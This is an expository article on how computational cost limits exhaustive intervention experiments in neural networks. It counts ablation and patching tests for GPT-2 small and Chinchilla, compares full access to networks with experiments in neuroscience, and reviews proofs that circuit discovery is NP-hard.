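# Computational cost as a limit on exhaustive interventions in neural networks

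## What interventions on a network are, and how many a complete test needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Anyone who has a copy of a network can read its parameters, record every intermediate value it computes on an input, and overwrite any of those values during a run to see how the output changes. Overwriting a value in this way is called an intervention. Interventions are a standard experimental tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

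In principle, researchers can overwrite any value in a network, but a large language model has billions of them, each test requires another run of the network, and there are too many possible combinations for any computer to test. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that full access has removed the limits that led earlier experimenters to assign functions to the wrong parts of brains and organisms. Others see the computation required as a new limit, expect fast estimates to make up for most of the missing tests, or doubt that even a complete set of tests would show how a network works. These views are hard to judge without knowing what a single test involves and how many a complete set would contain.

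### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments are on transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept for each position in the text. Every later part of the network adds its output to this total.

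Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with keys from that position and the earlier ones. It then mixes another set of vectors from those positions, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query more closely, and adds the result to the residual stream. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, sit between the layers of attention heads and work on one position at a time. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a fixed non-linear function and feeds the result back into the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass.

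GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. Researchers can treat each head as one component, treat the same head at each position in the text as a separate component, or use single neurons or whole layers instead. Nothing in the network determines the choice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that neurons and heads often don't correspond to functional roles, and they reject the idea that a network has one correct division into parts. The choice greatly affects how much computation testing takes, because the same network can have a few dozen components or a few billion.

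### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output gets worse. Removing the contribution means replacing it with some other number, and the choice of number affects the result. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives somebody a drink, and the sentence breaks off just before the recipient's name. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Setting an attention head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing also removes. The researchers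 therefore used mean ablation, replacing the output with its average over sentences that follow the same templates but contain three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that some name belongs at this point in the sentence, but not which name it is or that one of the names occurs twice, which are the facts the model needs for the task.

Zeros and averages share a weakness, which is that the network may never produce such values on any real input. Activation patching takes the replacement from an actual run on a different input. It needs a prompt pair: one prompt on which the behaviour occurs, and a contrasting prompt that supplies the replacement values. In a pair from Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the first prompt names the city Barcelona and leaves the country for the network to fill in, while the contrasting prompt names Beijing. Researchers run the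 network on the Beijing prompt and store its internal values. They run it on the Barcelona prompt and note how probable it makes "Spain". Then they run the Barcelona prompt again, but at one chosen component they overwrite the value with the one from the Beijing run and let everything downstream recompute. Kramár and colleagues define the effect of component c as

effect(c) = L(M(x | c ← c(x′))) − L(M(x))

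where x is the Barcelona prompt, x′ is the Beijing prompt, c(x′) is the value of the component on x′, M gives the network's output and L is a measure of the behaviour. The arrow means that the researchers set the value by hand, whatever the earlier layers computed. Kramár and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability as L, so a patch that lowered the probability of "Spain" from 0.9 to 0.3 would have an effect of ln 3, or about 1.1. Patching in the opposite direction is also common: run the Beijing prompt, insert one value from the Barcelona run, and see how far the right answer comes back.

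A single prompt pair is rarely enough to determine a component's importance. If the component has the same value on both prompts, patching it has no effect, even if the network depends heavily on it for other prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect over many pairs. This average can still be zero for a component that matters, if the component helps on half the pairs and harms equally on the other half.

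The same formula applies to a set of components, which researchers overwrite together in one run to measure their joint effect. If patching a and b together has an effect different from effect(a) + effect(b), the two components interact, and testing each one separately cannot reveal this.

Activation patching alters a component's value for every later part of the network, so the result mixes the component's direct effect on the output with its effect through components in later layers. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. They choose a head and a set of receivers, which may be other heads or the output. They then run the network on the original sentence but let the head's replacement value reach only the receivers, through the residual stream and the MLPs, without passing through any other head. From the receivers onward, the network computes normally.

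Wang and colleagues first took the output as the receiver and tested every head at the final position of the sentence. Patching three heads (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, head 0 in layer 10) sharply reduced the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one, and patching two others increased it. They then made the three helpful heads the receivers, patched every head's contribution to their queries, and found four more heads that mattered. They kept working backwards this way, added other kinds of analysis, and proposed a circuit of 26 heads.

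Later, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) classed path patching as an intervention on the connections between variables, whereas activation patching intervenes on the variables themselves. Under the formal definitions in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), patching a component is the same as simultaneously patching every connection that leaves it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the technique to any chosen set of routes from input to output. It rewrites the network on paper so that wherever one part feeds several others, each of them gets a separate copy of that part. Every route then has its own copy of the input, so researchers can feed the contrasting prompt to some copies and the original prompt to the rest. This rewriting is easy to do mathematically, but it produces a very long list of routes to test.

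### Localization, and what full access seemed to offer

Researchers use these techniques for localization, the assignment of a function to a particular part of a system. The idea is older than neural networks. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 2010), a study of how life scientists arrive at explanations, treats localization as one of two rules of thumb. The other is decomposition, the attempt to separate a system into parts and tasks. The book allows for three outcomes. In simple, or direct, localization, one part performs the whole function. In complex localization, several parts each perform a distinct piece of it. In an integrated system, the function depends so much on how the parts interact that researchers cannot state what any one part does without referring to the others.

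Partial access to a system can make a function look more localized than it is. If an experimenter can remove only one part, and the function disappears when they do, the function seems to be located there, even if five parts they could not reach are just as necessary. Historical lesion studies of the brain faced a severe form of this problem. Neural networks seem to avoid it, because researchers can reach every component, change one value without damaging its neighbours, restore the original, and repeat the run on an identical input. If every part can be tested, the reasoning goes, untested parts can no longer mislead anyone. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) applies decomposition and localization directly to neural networks, and sees no reason in principle why a strategy that succeeded in biology and neuroscience should do worse on them.

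The number of tests needed depends on which outcome is true. If one component performs the whole task, a sweep that changes each component once will find it. A sweep will usually also reveal several components with separate tasks, as several effects. It may miss an integrated system, which is distinguished by the interactions between its components. *Decomposing complexity* (White, 2016), a thesis on biochemical pathways, attributes the difficulty to context, because a part can follow one causal law in isolation and a different one inside the whole. In a network, a sweep measures each component's effect in a single context, with every other component intact. Redundancy makes that context misleading. For example, Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are removed. A complete test would therefore have to cover combinations of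 components.

### Counting the tests

The counts that matter are plain arithmetic. If a network has n components, a sweep needs n interventions. Each component can pair with n − 1 others and the order makes no difference, so testing all pairs needs n(n − 1)/2. Testing all subsets needs 2ⁿ, because every component is either changed or left alone. Each prompt pair requires the whole set of runs again, so all of these figures need multiplying by the number of prompt pairs. (Two further runs per pair, one on each prompt, supply the stored values and the baseline. They are too few to matter.)

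GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, is a convenient small example. Kramár and colleagues consider a much larger model, Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022 and which has 70 billion parameters. They count each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt as a separate component, which gives 2.7 × 10⁹ components.

| What researchers change | Interventions per prompt pair | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Chinchilla (2.7 × 10⁹ neuron components) |
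|---|---|---|---|
| Each component alone | n | 144 | 2.7 × 10⁹ |
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 10,296 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Every triple | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 487,344 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Every subset | 2ⁿ | 2 × 10⁴³ | a number of over 800 million digits |

A computer that runs GPT-2 small a thousand times a second could test each of the model's 144 heads on one prompt pair in a seventh of a second, every pair of heads in ten seconds, and every triple in about eight minutes. Testing every subset would take about 7 × 10³² years. Searching only for circuits of moderate size would take far less time, but still too long to be feasible. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, and testing all of the roughly 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144 would take about 10¹⁸ years on the same computer.

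Treating each head at each position as a separate component further increases the number of runs needed. Wang and colleagues report that their 26 heads amount to 1.1 per cent of the combinations of head and position, which implies about 2,400 components on sentences of that length. Testing each component once is still easily manageable at 2,400 runs, but testing every pair of components would take nearly three million, again for a single prompt pair.

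The number of routes through the network also multiplies with each layer. A route from input to output that uses at most one head per layer has 13 options at each of the 12 layers, since it can pass through one of 12 heads or skip the layer. That gives 13¹² routes, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. At a thousand runs a second, testing each route once would take around 740 years. This count is an underestimate because it leaves out the MLPs, the positions in the text and the different ways a route can enter a head, which are through its query, its keys or the vectors that it mixes. It also covers only tests of one route at a time. Path patching can act on any set of routes, so the number of possible experiments is 2 raised to the power of 2.3 × 10¹³, which has about seven trillion digits.

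Wang and colleagues avoided this by searching backwards from the output. Each stage required at most 144 path patches per receiver on a given pair of sentences, and only heads that passed one stage became receivers in the next. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* offers some reason to expect such a search to work: in networks with a residual stream, a small number of fairly short routes often, but not always, contributes most of the effect. A head whose influence shows only when several routes change together can fail at every stage, and the search would then miss it.

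### What one sweep of a large model costs

For Chinchilla, even the row of the table that needs the least compute needs a lot of it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the model's dimensions: 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, and MLPs four times as wide, with 32,768 neurons per layer. Multiplying 32,768 neurons by 80 layers and 1,024 positions gives 2.68 × 10⁹, which agrees with Kramár and colleagues' figure.

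A forward pass uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so it needs roughly 2 operations × 70 billion parameters × 1,024 tokens, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. (Comparing queries with keys and mixing the results adds about 2 per cent at this prompt length.) The sweep runs one forward pass for each of 2.7 × 10⁹ components, so it needs about 3.9 × 10²³ operations.

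Training Chinchilla took a similar amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues gave it the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, or 6.3 × 10²³ by a slightly more exact count. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.63 × 10²³. By any of these figures, a single sweep on a single prompt pair takes between 60 and 70 per cent as many operations as training the model did.

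That ratio depends on how many tokens the sweep and training each process, and how much computation each token takes. The sweep runs 2.7 × 10⁹ prompts of 1,024 tokens each through the network, about 2.8 trillion tokens, which is twice the 1.4 trillion used to train Chinchilla. Training takes three times as much computation per token, because it also needs a backward pass to compute gradients, which Hoffmann and colleagues count as two forward passes. The sweep therefore takes about two thirds as much computation as training. This ratio is specific to Chinchilla. If a network of the same shape had been trained on ten times as much text, the sweep would take the same amount of computation, but that would be only about 7 per cent of the computation used in training.

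Doubling the prompt length doubles both the number of neuron components and the compute needed for each run, so the sweep takes four times as much compute. A prompt of 100 tokens would reduce the total by a factor of about a hundred, to well under 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

Reusing stored results lowers the figure further. A patch in layer 40 leaves layers 1 to 39 unchanged, and a patch at token 500 leaves tokens 1 to 499 unchanged, because a transformer of this type passes information only forwards through the text. A program that stores those results and recomputes only the rest does about a quarter of the work on average, if the components are spread evenly over layers and positions. The sweep then takes around 10²³ operations, a sixth of the training compute. But this reduction is a constant factor, and testing many prompt pairs easily outweighs it. Kramár and colleagues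 used 120 prompt pairs in one of their experiments on smaller models. A full sweep of Chinchilla's neurons on 120 pairs of 1,024 tokens would take about 80 times the training compute without reuse of stored results, and about 20 times with it.

Testing coarser components saves more compute than clever programming does. Chinchilla has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, or 5,120 in all. If researchers treat each head as one component across all positions, a sweep needs 5,120 runs and about a millionth of the compute used in training. Testing all pairs of heads would take 13 million runs, or 0.3 per cent of the training compute. Testing all triples, some 22 billion of them, would take between five and six times as much compute as training. Kramár and colleagues note that much of the literature patches large components on short prompts, where compute is not a problem and their own faster method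 would bring no benefit. Whether testing every component takes too much compute therefore depends on the components. It does for neurons at every position of a long prompt, but not for single heads or pairs of heads.

No such workaround is available for pairs of neurons. Testing all 3.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs would take about 5 × 10³² operations, as many as training Chinchilla 900 million times, and would cover only one behaviour on one prompt pair. Computational demands of this kind led researchers to attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate every component's effect. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents this method as a response to the computational complexity of activation patching.

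### What more computing buys

Faster computers and bigger budgets make exhaustive testing more feasible, but how much they help depends almost entirely on whether researchers need to test combinations of components. A laboratory that can run 2.7 billion forward passes could complete one sweep of Chinchilla's neurons. It could instead use those passes to test all the pairs among about 73,000 components, or all the subsets of 31 components.

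With a thousand times as much computing, the laboratory could sweep a thousand times as many components, or 2.7 trillion. Tests of all pairs could cover about 2.3 million components, 32 times as many as before, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components and the square root of 1,000 is about 32. Tests of all subsets could cover 41 components, only ten more than before, because each additional component doubles the number of subsets and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. To test every subset of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the laboratory would have to multiply its computing by about another 8 × 10³⁰.

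## The view that full access removes the old experimental limits

No laboratory will ever test every subset of GPT-2 small's heads, but anyone with a copy of the model can switch off any one head exactly and reversibly in a fraction of a second. Nobody can do that to an arbitrary part of a living brain, and neuroscientists who work with artificial networks consider this difference very important. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed that neuroscientists try their methods of analysis on artificial networks to learn whether those methods produce true explanations. She and David Bau made the same case in *Testing methods of neural systems understanding* (2023). Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, quote their reason, which is that networks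 "are fully observable and perturbable", so experiments on them are easier, faster and more thorough than experiments on brains. Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, adds that proving causality is "much easier" in a network because researchers can easily perturb and lesion it.

Interpretability researchers make similar claims. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) imagine that neuroscientists "might give a great deal" for the access to weights that researchers studying artificial networks "get for free". The view also appears in a 2026 review of research on how brains combine the senses, *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, which describes networks as "fully observable" and "fully malleable", and therefore open to experiments impossible in living animals.

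These researchers claim only that networks lack the obstacles that kept biologists from running the experiments they wanted to run. None of them claims that access makes a network easy to understand. Voss and colleagues write that anyone can observe every activation, weight and gradient, and that the hard part is working out what the values represent. In Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025), the neuroscientist Martin Schrimpf says, "We have all the information with these models", but adds that it is very difficult to parse.

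### What access allows, and which obstacles it removes

Researchers can record every value that a network computes on an input. Biologists usually record only some of an animal's neurons, so when their data don't fit an explanation, they can blame something they did not record. Lindsay lists the usual candidates, including chemical modulation, input from another brain region and a change in the animal's behavioural state. Researchers studying a network can't blame missing recordings in this way. Lindsay considers their access far better than what biologists have even for *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons.

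Partial recording has also influenced what biologists look for. When they could record only one neuron at a time, they tended to assume that a neuron with a strong, selective response to a stimulus was important for processing it. Several studies that Lindsay cites tested this assumption in artificial neural networks, where researchers could compare the selectivity of single neurons with performance on the task. Selectivity mattered far less than the neuroscience literature suggests, and strong selectivity was sometimes associated with worse performance.

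Researchers can also alter any component exactly. Lindsay notes that manipulating brains is often infeasible and rarely as precise as experimenters would like, so they have to build explanations from correlations between activity and behaviour. Optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons, was a major advance because it lets neuroscientists temporarily silence neurons or force them to fire. According to the note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, both operations are trivial in an artificial network, where researchers can also edit individual parameters.

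This precision lets researchers separate changes that occur together in the brain. When an animal attends to one part of a scene, some neurons respond more strongly, and some also shift the region of the scene to which they respond. Either change might explain why attention improves performance. One study in Lindsay's review isolated the stronger responses in a network and found that they alone were "both necessary and sufficient" to explain the improvement. Another tested whether a vision network uses an object's location to recognize the object. The network had recurrent connections, which feed activity back into earlier stages of processing. The researchers replaced the feedback that an image normally produces with feedback from an image in which the object was in a different place, which is the same technique as activation patching. The results suggested that the location information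 was crucial.

After intervening on an artificial network, researchers can restore the original value and repeat the identical run. Surgical lesions are permanent, so biologists often have to compare a damaged animal with a different, healthy one. Brains also respond a little differently each time to the same stimulus, so biologists average over many trials. Most artificial networks have no internal noise and give the same response to the same input, so one patched run and one unpatched run are enough to show whether the patch changes the output for a given prompt.

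A network does not tire, learn from being tested, need time to recover or die, any of which can cut short a series of experiments on an animal. The philosophers Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, add that research with networks does not depend on ethical approval or on finding a suitable species. Researchers can also make as many networks as their computing budget allows them to run. In one study Lindsay describes, researchers trained thousands of artificial agents to manipulate an object. By silencing neurons that represented the value of the agent's situation or its policy for acting, they showed that the agents' performance depended on those neurons. They then looked for the same representations in mice, which was necessary because, as Lindsay stresses, a mechanism found in a network gives only indirect support for the same mechanism in a brain.

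Finally, researchers know the full wiring of an artificial network and the strength of every connection. Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping connectomes, the diagrams of which neurons connect to which. Voss and colleagues point out that a connectome only shows which weights are not zero. It does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

Anyone who has the weights can answer some questions by calculation, without running an experiment. Suppose that one layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the next layer multiplies the result by W₂. If researchers ignore the non-linear function between the layers, the influence of neuron j on neuron i two layers later is

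(W₂W₁)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (W₂)ᵢₖ (W₁)ₖⱼ

For each neuron k in between, the formula multiplies the strength of the connection from j to k by that of the connection from k to i, then adds up the products. Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights. They applied them to InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which one neuron detects black and white at the centre of the area it covers. Its strongest inputs come from neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights showed that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the centre.

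Expanded weights can mislead when the non-linear function matters. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors, which respond where fine detail meets coarse detail, whichever side each is on. An earlier neuron that responds to fine detail excites such a detector in some images and inhibits it in others. These influences cancel out in the expanded weights, so the earlier neuron appears to have no influence. Researchers have to look at how the network behaves on particular inputs to discover that it does.

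### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook, like Rabiza, want researchers to study networks with the methods that worked on organisms. They object to explaining one output at a time. For example, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the decisive part of the image does not explain why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers could explain this only after they had systematically studied the model's internals and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

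Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on how InceptionV1 detects curves. For each neuron, Olah's team generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families, and traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input. To check that the neurons detected curves in general and not particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. Biologists cannot build a piece of visual cortex to check their account of it, but Olah's team could build a curve detector. They set its weights by hand according to their explanation, without any training, and it responded very similarly to the original.

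That circuit contains about 50,000 parameters. The Transmitter's *Trading places* quotes a 2020 article in which Olah and colleagues ask what would happen if people were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Chinchilla has 2.6 million MLP neurons. At one minute each, tracing them would take about 44,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work for one person.

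Kästner and Crook accept that nobody can examine the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 one by one, but they argue that nobody needs to, because the same patterns recur many times within a network, as the families in InceptionV1 do, and a fairly abstract description is often good enough. They also expect findings about one model to carry over to others. These are plausible predictions about how networks are organized, but access does not guarantee that they are true. If an important mechanism occurs only once and resembles nothing else in the network, researchers who study the recurring patterns will miss it.

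### What is possible in principle and what is possible in practice

Kästner and Crook also consider the objection that biologists still do not understand the brain, so their methods are a poor model to follow. They reply, in part, that with AI systems "we can perform any conceivable experiment with arbitrary precision". This is close to true in the sense that researchers can carry out whichever experiment they choose, but they cannot carry out all of them.

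Full access to a network prevents untested parts from misleading researchers only if they run every test that might change their conclusion. In practice, they can test each attention head in GPT-2 small individually, but not every subset of those heads, and few have enough compute to test each of Chinchilla's neurons even once.

Lindsay's argument for studying networks is about what researchers can do in practice, so limits on computing power bear on it directly. She grants that neuroscientists could in theory validate their tools on real brains too, but complains that the experiment they need is often infeasible and that they can never work as thoroughly or as quickly as they could on a network. A defender of the view might answer that only the principle matters and that limited computing power is a temporary inconvenience, but by that standard networks would lose much of their advantage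 over brains.

Kästner and Crook's own definition of opacity, which they take from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, leads to a similar conclusion. A system is opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of the elements that matter for their purposes. A network can therefore be opaque to a person who has all of its weights, because access only allows them to acquire that knowledge, which still takes time and computing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the time and computing required can be prohibitive. They write that the value of full access "might be overstated", and support this with proofs that some basic searches for circuits are intractable.

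### Which advantages survive when most tests go unrun

Full access completely removes the old limits on recording, because a single forward pass computes every value there is to record on a prompt. For Chinchilla's neurons, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion values, or about five gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Calculation from the weights also remains feasible, and its results do not depend on a particular prompt. Chinchilla's MLP neurons form about 3.4 trillion pairs with one neuron in an earlier layer than the other. Multiplying out the weights to find the strength of the direct connection in every pair would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, as many as 400 forward passes. (This ignores some rescaling between layers and all indirect connections.) The difficulty is interpreting the 3.4 trillion resulting numbers. Voss and colleagues generally look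 at the largest weights because the long tail of small ones is impractical to inspect, and they admit they do not know how much of the explanation lies in that tail.

Researchers can make exact changes to a network and repeat each test exactly, so a test's reliability does not depend on how many others are run. Each test also leaves the network unchanged, so other researchers can later run the tests that were not run, on the same system and under the same conditions.

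Neural networks do not tire, need time to recover or die, as laboratory animals do. This advantage is less valuable because it mainly lets experimenters run more tests, and in a study of single neurons on long prompts, the computing budget now limits the number of tests, as the animal once did.

The excuses that Lindsay wanted to abolish also return in a new form. When an explanation of a network fails, a researcher can no longer blame an unrecorded region, but can blame an untested interaction. This excuse is easier to refute than the biological ones were, but only if the researcher names the components involved. Anyone with the model can then patch those components jointly and check the claim, usually within seconds.

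Full access also lets researchers choose which tests to run. Earlier experimenters often had to study the parts they could reach, but researchers with full access to a network can test components at random and learn something about the ones they leave out. If 3,000 randomly chosen neuron components of Chinchilla all have negligible effects on a prompt pair, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.1 per cent of all the components have larger effects. But 0.1 per cent of 2.7 billion components is 2.7 million, so a sample of this size could easily miss a circuit of a few hundred neurons.

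## The view that intractability sets a new limit

According to the view that intractability sets a new limit, no method can find circuits in a practical number of tests on every network, at least for many of the questions that researchers ask about circuits. Nobody can test every subset of components, and random sampling can easily miss a small circuit. Researchers with full access to a network can also study its weights, use each result to choose the next test, and skip groups of subsets that earlier results make irrelevant. A clever enough method might find a circuit this way in a few thousand tests on some networks, but not on all of them, according to this view. The argument rests on mathematical proofs, which would hold however fast computers became.

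### Large search spaces and intractable problems

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy. Suppose a road joins every pair of 20 towns. There are about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ routes from one town to another that visit no town twice, yet a navigation program can find the shortest in roughly 400 steps, because the number of steps in the standard method grows only with the square of the number of towns. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) uses shortest routes as an example in its argument about brains. Other neuroscientists had warned that neurons have too many possible interactions to study, but that left open whether a shortcut exists.

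Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every instance of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size, such as n² or n³. Nobody has found such a method for CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a clique of size k. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. A clique is a group of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge. Anyone can check a proposed clique quickly by looking up its k(k − 1)/2 pairs, but finding one seems to take far more work, since a graph of 100 vertices has about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20.

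Problems whose solutions are quick to check in this way make up the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. CLIQUE is NP-complete, and so are hundreds of other problems, many of them commercially important. A fast method for any of them would mean that P, the class of problems with fast methods, equals NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but after decades of failed attempts to find such a method, most computer scientists believe they do.

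An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if its difficulty comes from a single aspect that stays small in practice. In a search for a clique of k = 10 vertices in a graph of n = 10,000, a method that took 2ᵏ × n steps would need about ten million, whereas one that took nᵏ steps would need 10⁴⁰. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method confines the rapid growth to a chosen quantity such as k, as 2ᵏ × n does, and fixed-parameter intractable if no method can. On an assumption similar to P ≠ NP and equally unproven, CLIQUE is intractable in this sense too, so the power of n keeps rising as the clique gets larger.

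Researchers might settle for a nearly right answer. A problem is inapproximable if no fast method can guarantee such an answer, but the term means little unless the guarantee is specified. The guarantee might be that a circuit has at most five more neurons than the smallest one, that it is at most 1 per cent larger, or that a method that makes random choices gives the right answer with high probability.

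### Six questions about a brain

Ramaswamy asked how many experiments a neuroscientist would need to understand how one animal's brain produces one behaviour. He imagined an idealised experimenter who has a complete wiring diagram, can stimulate or silence any set of neurons while recording all of them, and can choose each experiment based on earlier ones. Each experiment also shows whether the behaviour occurred.

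Someone who fully understood the brain's mechanism, he argued, could quickly answer some basic questions about it. He proposed six, which concern two kinds of sets of neurons. A sufficient circuit still produces the behaviour when all other neurons are silent. A vital set shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so silencing the whole set always abolishes the behaviour. Either kind is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do. The questions are:

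1. Find a sufficient circuit of k neurons, or establish that there is none.
2. Find a minimal sufficient circuit of k neurons, or establish that there is none.
3. Find the smallest sufficient circuit.
4. Find every neuron that belongs to all sufficient circuits.
5. Count the minimal vital sets of k neurons.
6. Find a minimal vital set of k neurons, or establish that there is none.

An experimenter cannot reliably answer Question 4 by silencing each neuron in turn and seeing whether the behaviour disappears, because silencing one neuron may abolish the behaviour while silencing several more brings it back. Ramaswamy designed circuits with this property. In them, the behaviour occurs only if all the neurons in the middle of the circuit fire, or if exactly k of them fire and those k are all connected to one another. Someone who silenced one neuron at a time would conclude that every neuron in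 the middle was indispensable, even if a sufficient circuit existed without most of them.

His proofs use reductions, which turn any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a fast method for the second would also solve the first. For question 1, he turned a graph into a small brain with a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and one middle neuron for each vertex. Two middle neurons connect when the graph has an edge between their vertices. A signal from the sensory neuron makes each middle neuron fire once, and a middle neuron fires a second time only if at least k − 1 of its neighbours have fired. The motor neuron responds to two successive volleys of k spikes. If the experimenter silences all but k of the middle neurons, the behaviour survives only if those k form a clique. The brain therefore has a sufficient circuit of k + 2 neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of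 size k.

Suppose someone had a schedule of experiments that answered question 1 quickly for every brain. They could take any graph, simulate the corresponding brain on a computer, run the schedule on the simulation, and so solve CLIQUE. Because the argument runs entirely inside a simulation, an exact simulation of the brain does not help the experimenter, and neither does knowing the wiring. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network is in the same position, and Ramaswamy suggested that a similar barrier might exist for deep networks.

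He concludes that no general method can answer any of the six questions with fewer than exponentially many experiments unless P = NP. This is slightly too strong. If P and NP differ, the work required can't be bounded by a fixed power of n, but it could still grow more slowly than an exponential. One such growth rate is n raised to the power of log₂ n, which for a thousand neurons is about 10³⁰, so the correction makes little practical difference. The proof also limits only the combined work of choosing experiments and running them, so an experimenter who could calculate for an unlimited time between experiments might need fewer of them.

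### Turning a graph into a network

Ramaswamy's proofs concern idealized brains. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved similar results for multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds only the next, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Their proofs assume that the researcher already has the whole network, including every weight, so knowing the weights cannot remove the difficulty.

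Their main proof about sufficient circuits also starts from CLIQUE, and a small example shows how it works. Take a graph with four vertices, A, B, C and D, and an edge between every pair except C and D. It has five edges. Does it contain a triangle, which is a clique of size 3? The reduction turns the graph into a network with four layers:

- one input neuron, which receives the value 1;
- four vertex neurons, each of which copies the input;
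- five edge neurons, each of which adds the values of its two vertex neurons and subtracts 1;
- one output neuron, which adds the values of the edge neurons and subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1, or 2 when k is 3.

That makes 11 neurons. Every neuron replaces a negative result with zero, and a final step turns the output into 1 if it is above zero and into 0 otherwise.

An edge neuron has the value 1 if both of its vertex neurons are present, and 0 otherwise. In the full network all five edge neurons have the value 1, so the output neuron computes 5 − 2 = 3, which the final step turns into 1. A smaller circuit gives the same output if at least three of its edge neurons are active. Three edges need at least three vertices, and three vertices can supply three edges only if they form a triangle. The smallest circuit that could work therefore has eight neurons: the input neuron, the output neuron, three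 vertex neurons and three edge neurons. A, B and C with their three edges make such a circuit. A, C and D do not, because no edge joins C and D, which leaves two active edge neurons and an output of 2 − 2 = 0.

In general, a graph with |V| vertices and |E| edges becomes a network of |V| + |E| + 2 neurons, which has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of size k. (Graphs with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges have no such clique, so they don't need to be converted.) Anyone with a fast, general method for finding small sufficient circuits could use it to find cliques in any graph.

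The network in this proof has only four layers, one input, one output, and no connection stronger than 1. The problem is therefore hard even without depth or complicated weights. The size of the circuit depends only on k, so the problem is fixed-parameter intractable even for someone who looks only for small circuits in shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues found that it becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the total number of neurons stays small, but in that case a researcher could try every subset.

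### Which searches are intractable

The table gives their main results. Some questions are about one input or a given set of inputs, and others are about every input the network could receive.

| What researchers want to find | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Complete for a class above NP |
| A limited number of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
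| A limited number of neurons whose patching produces the other prompt's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The number of sufficient circuits of limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
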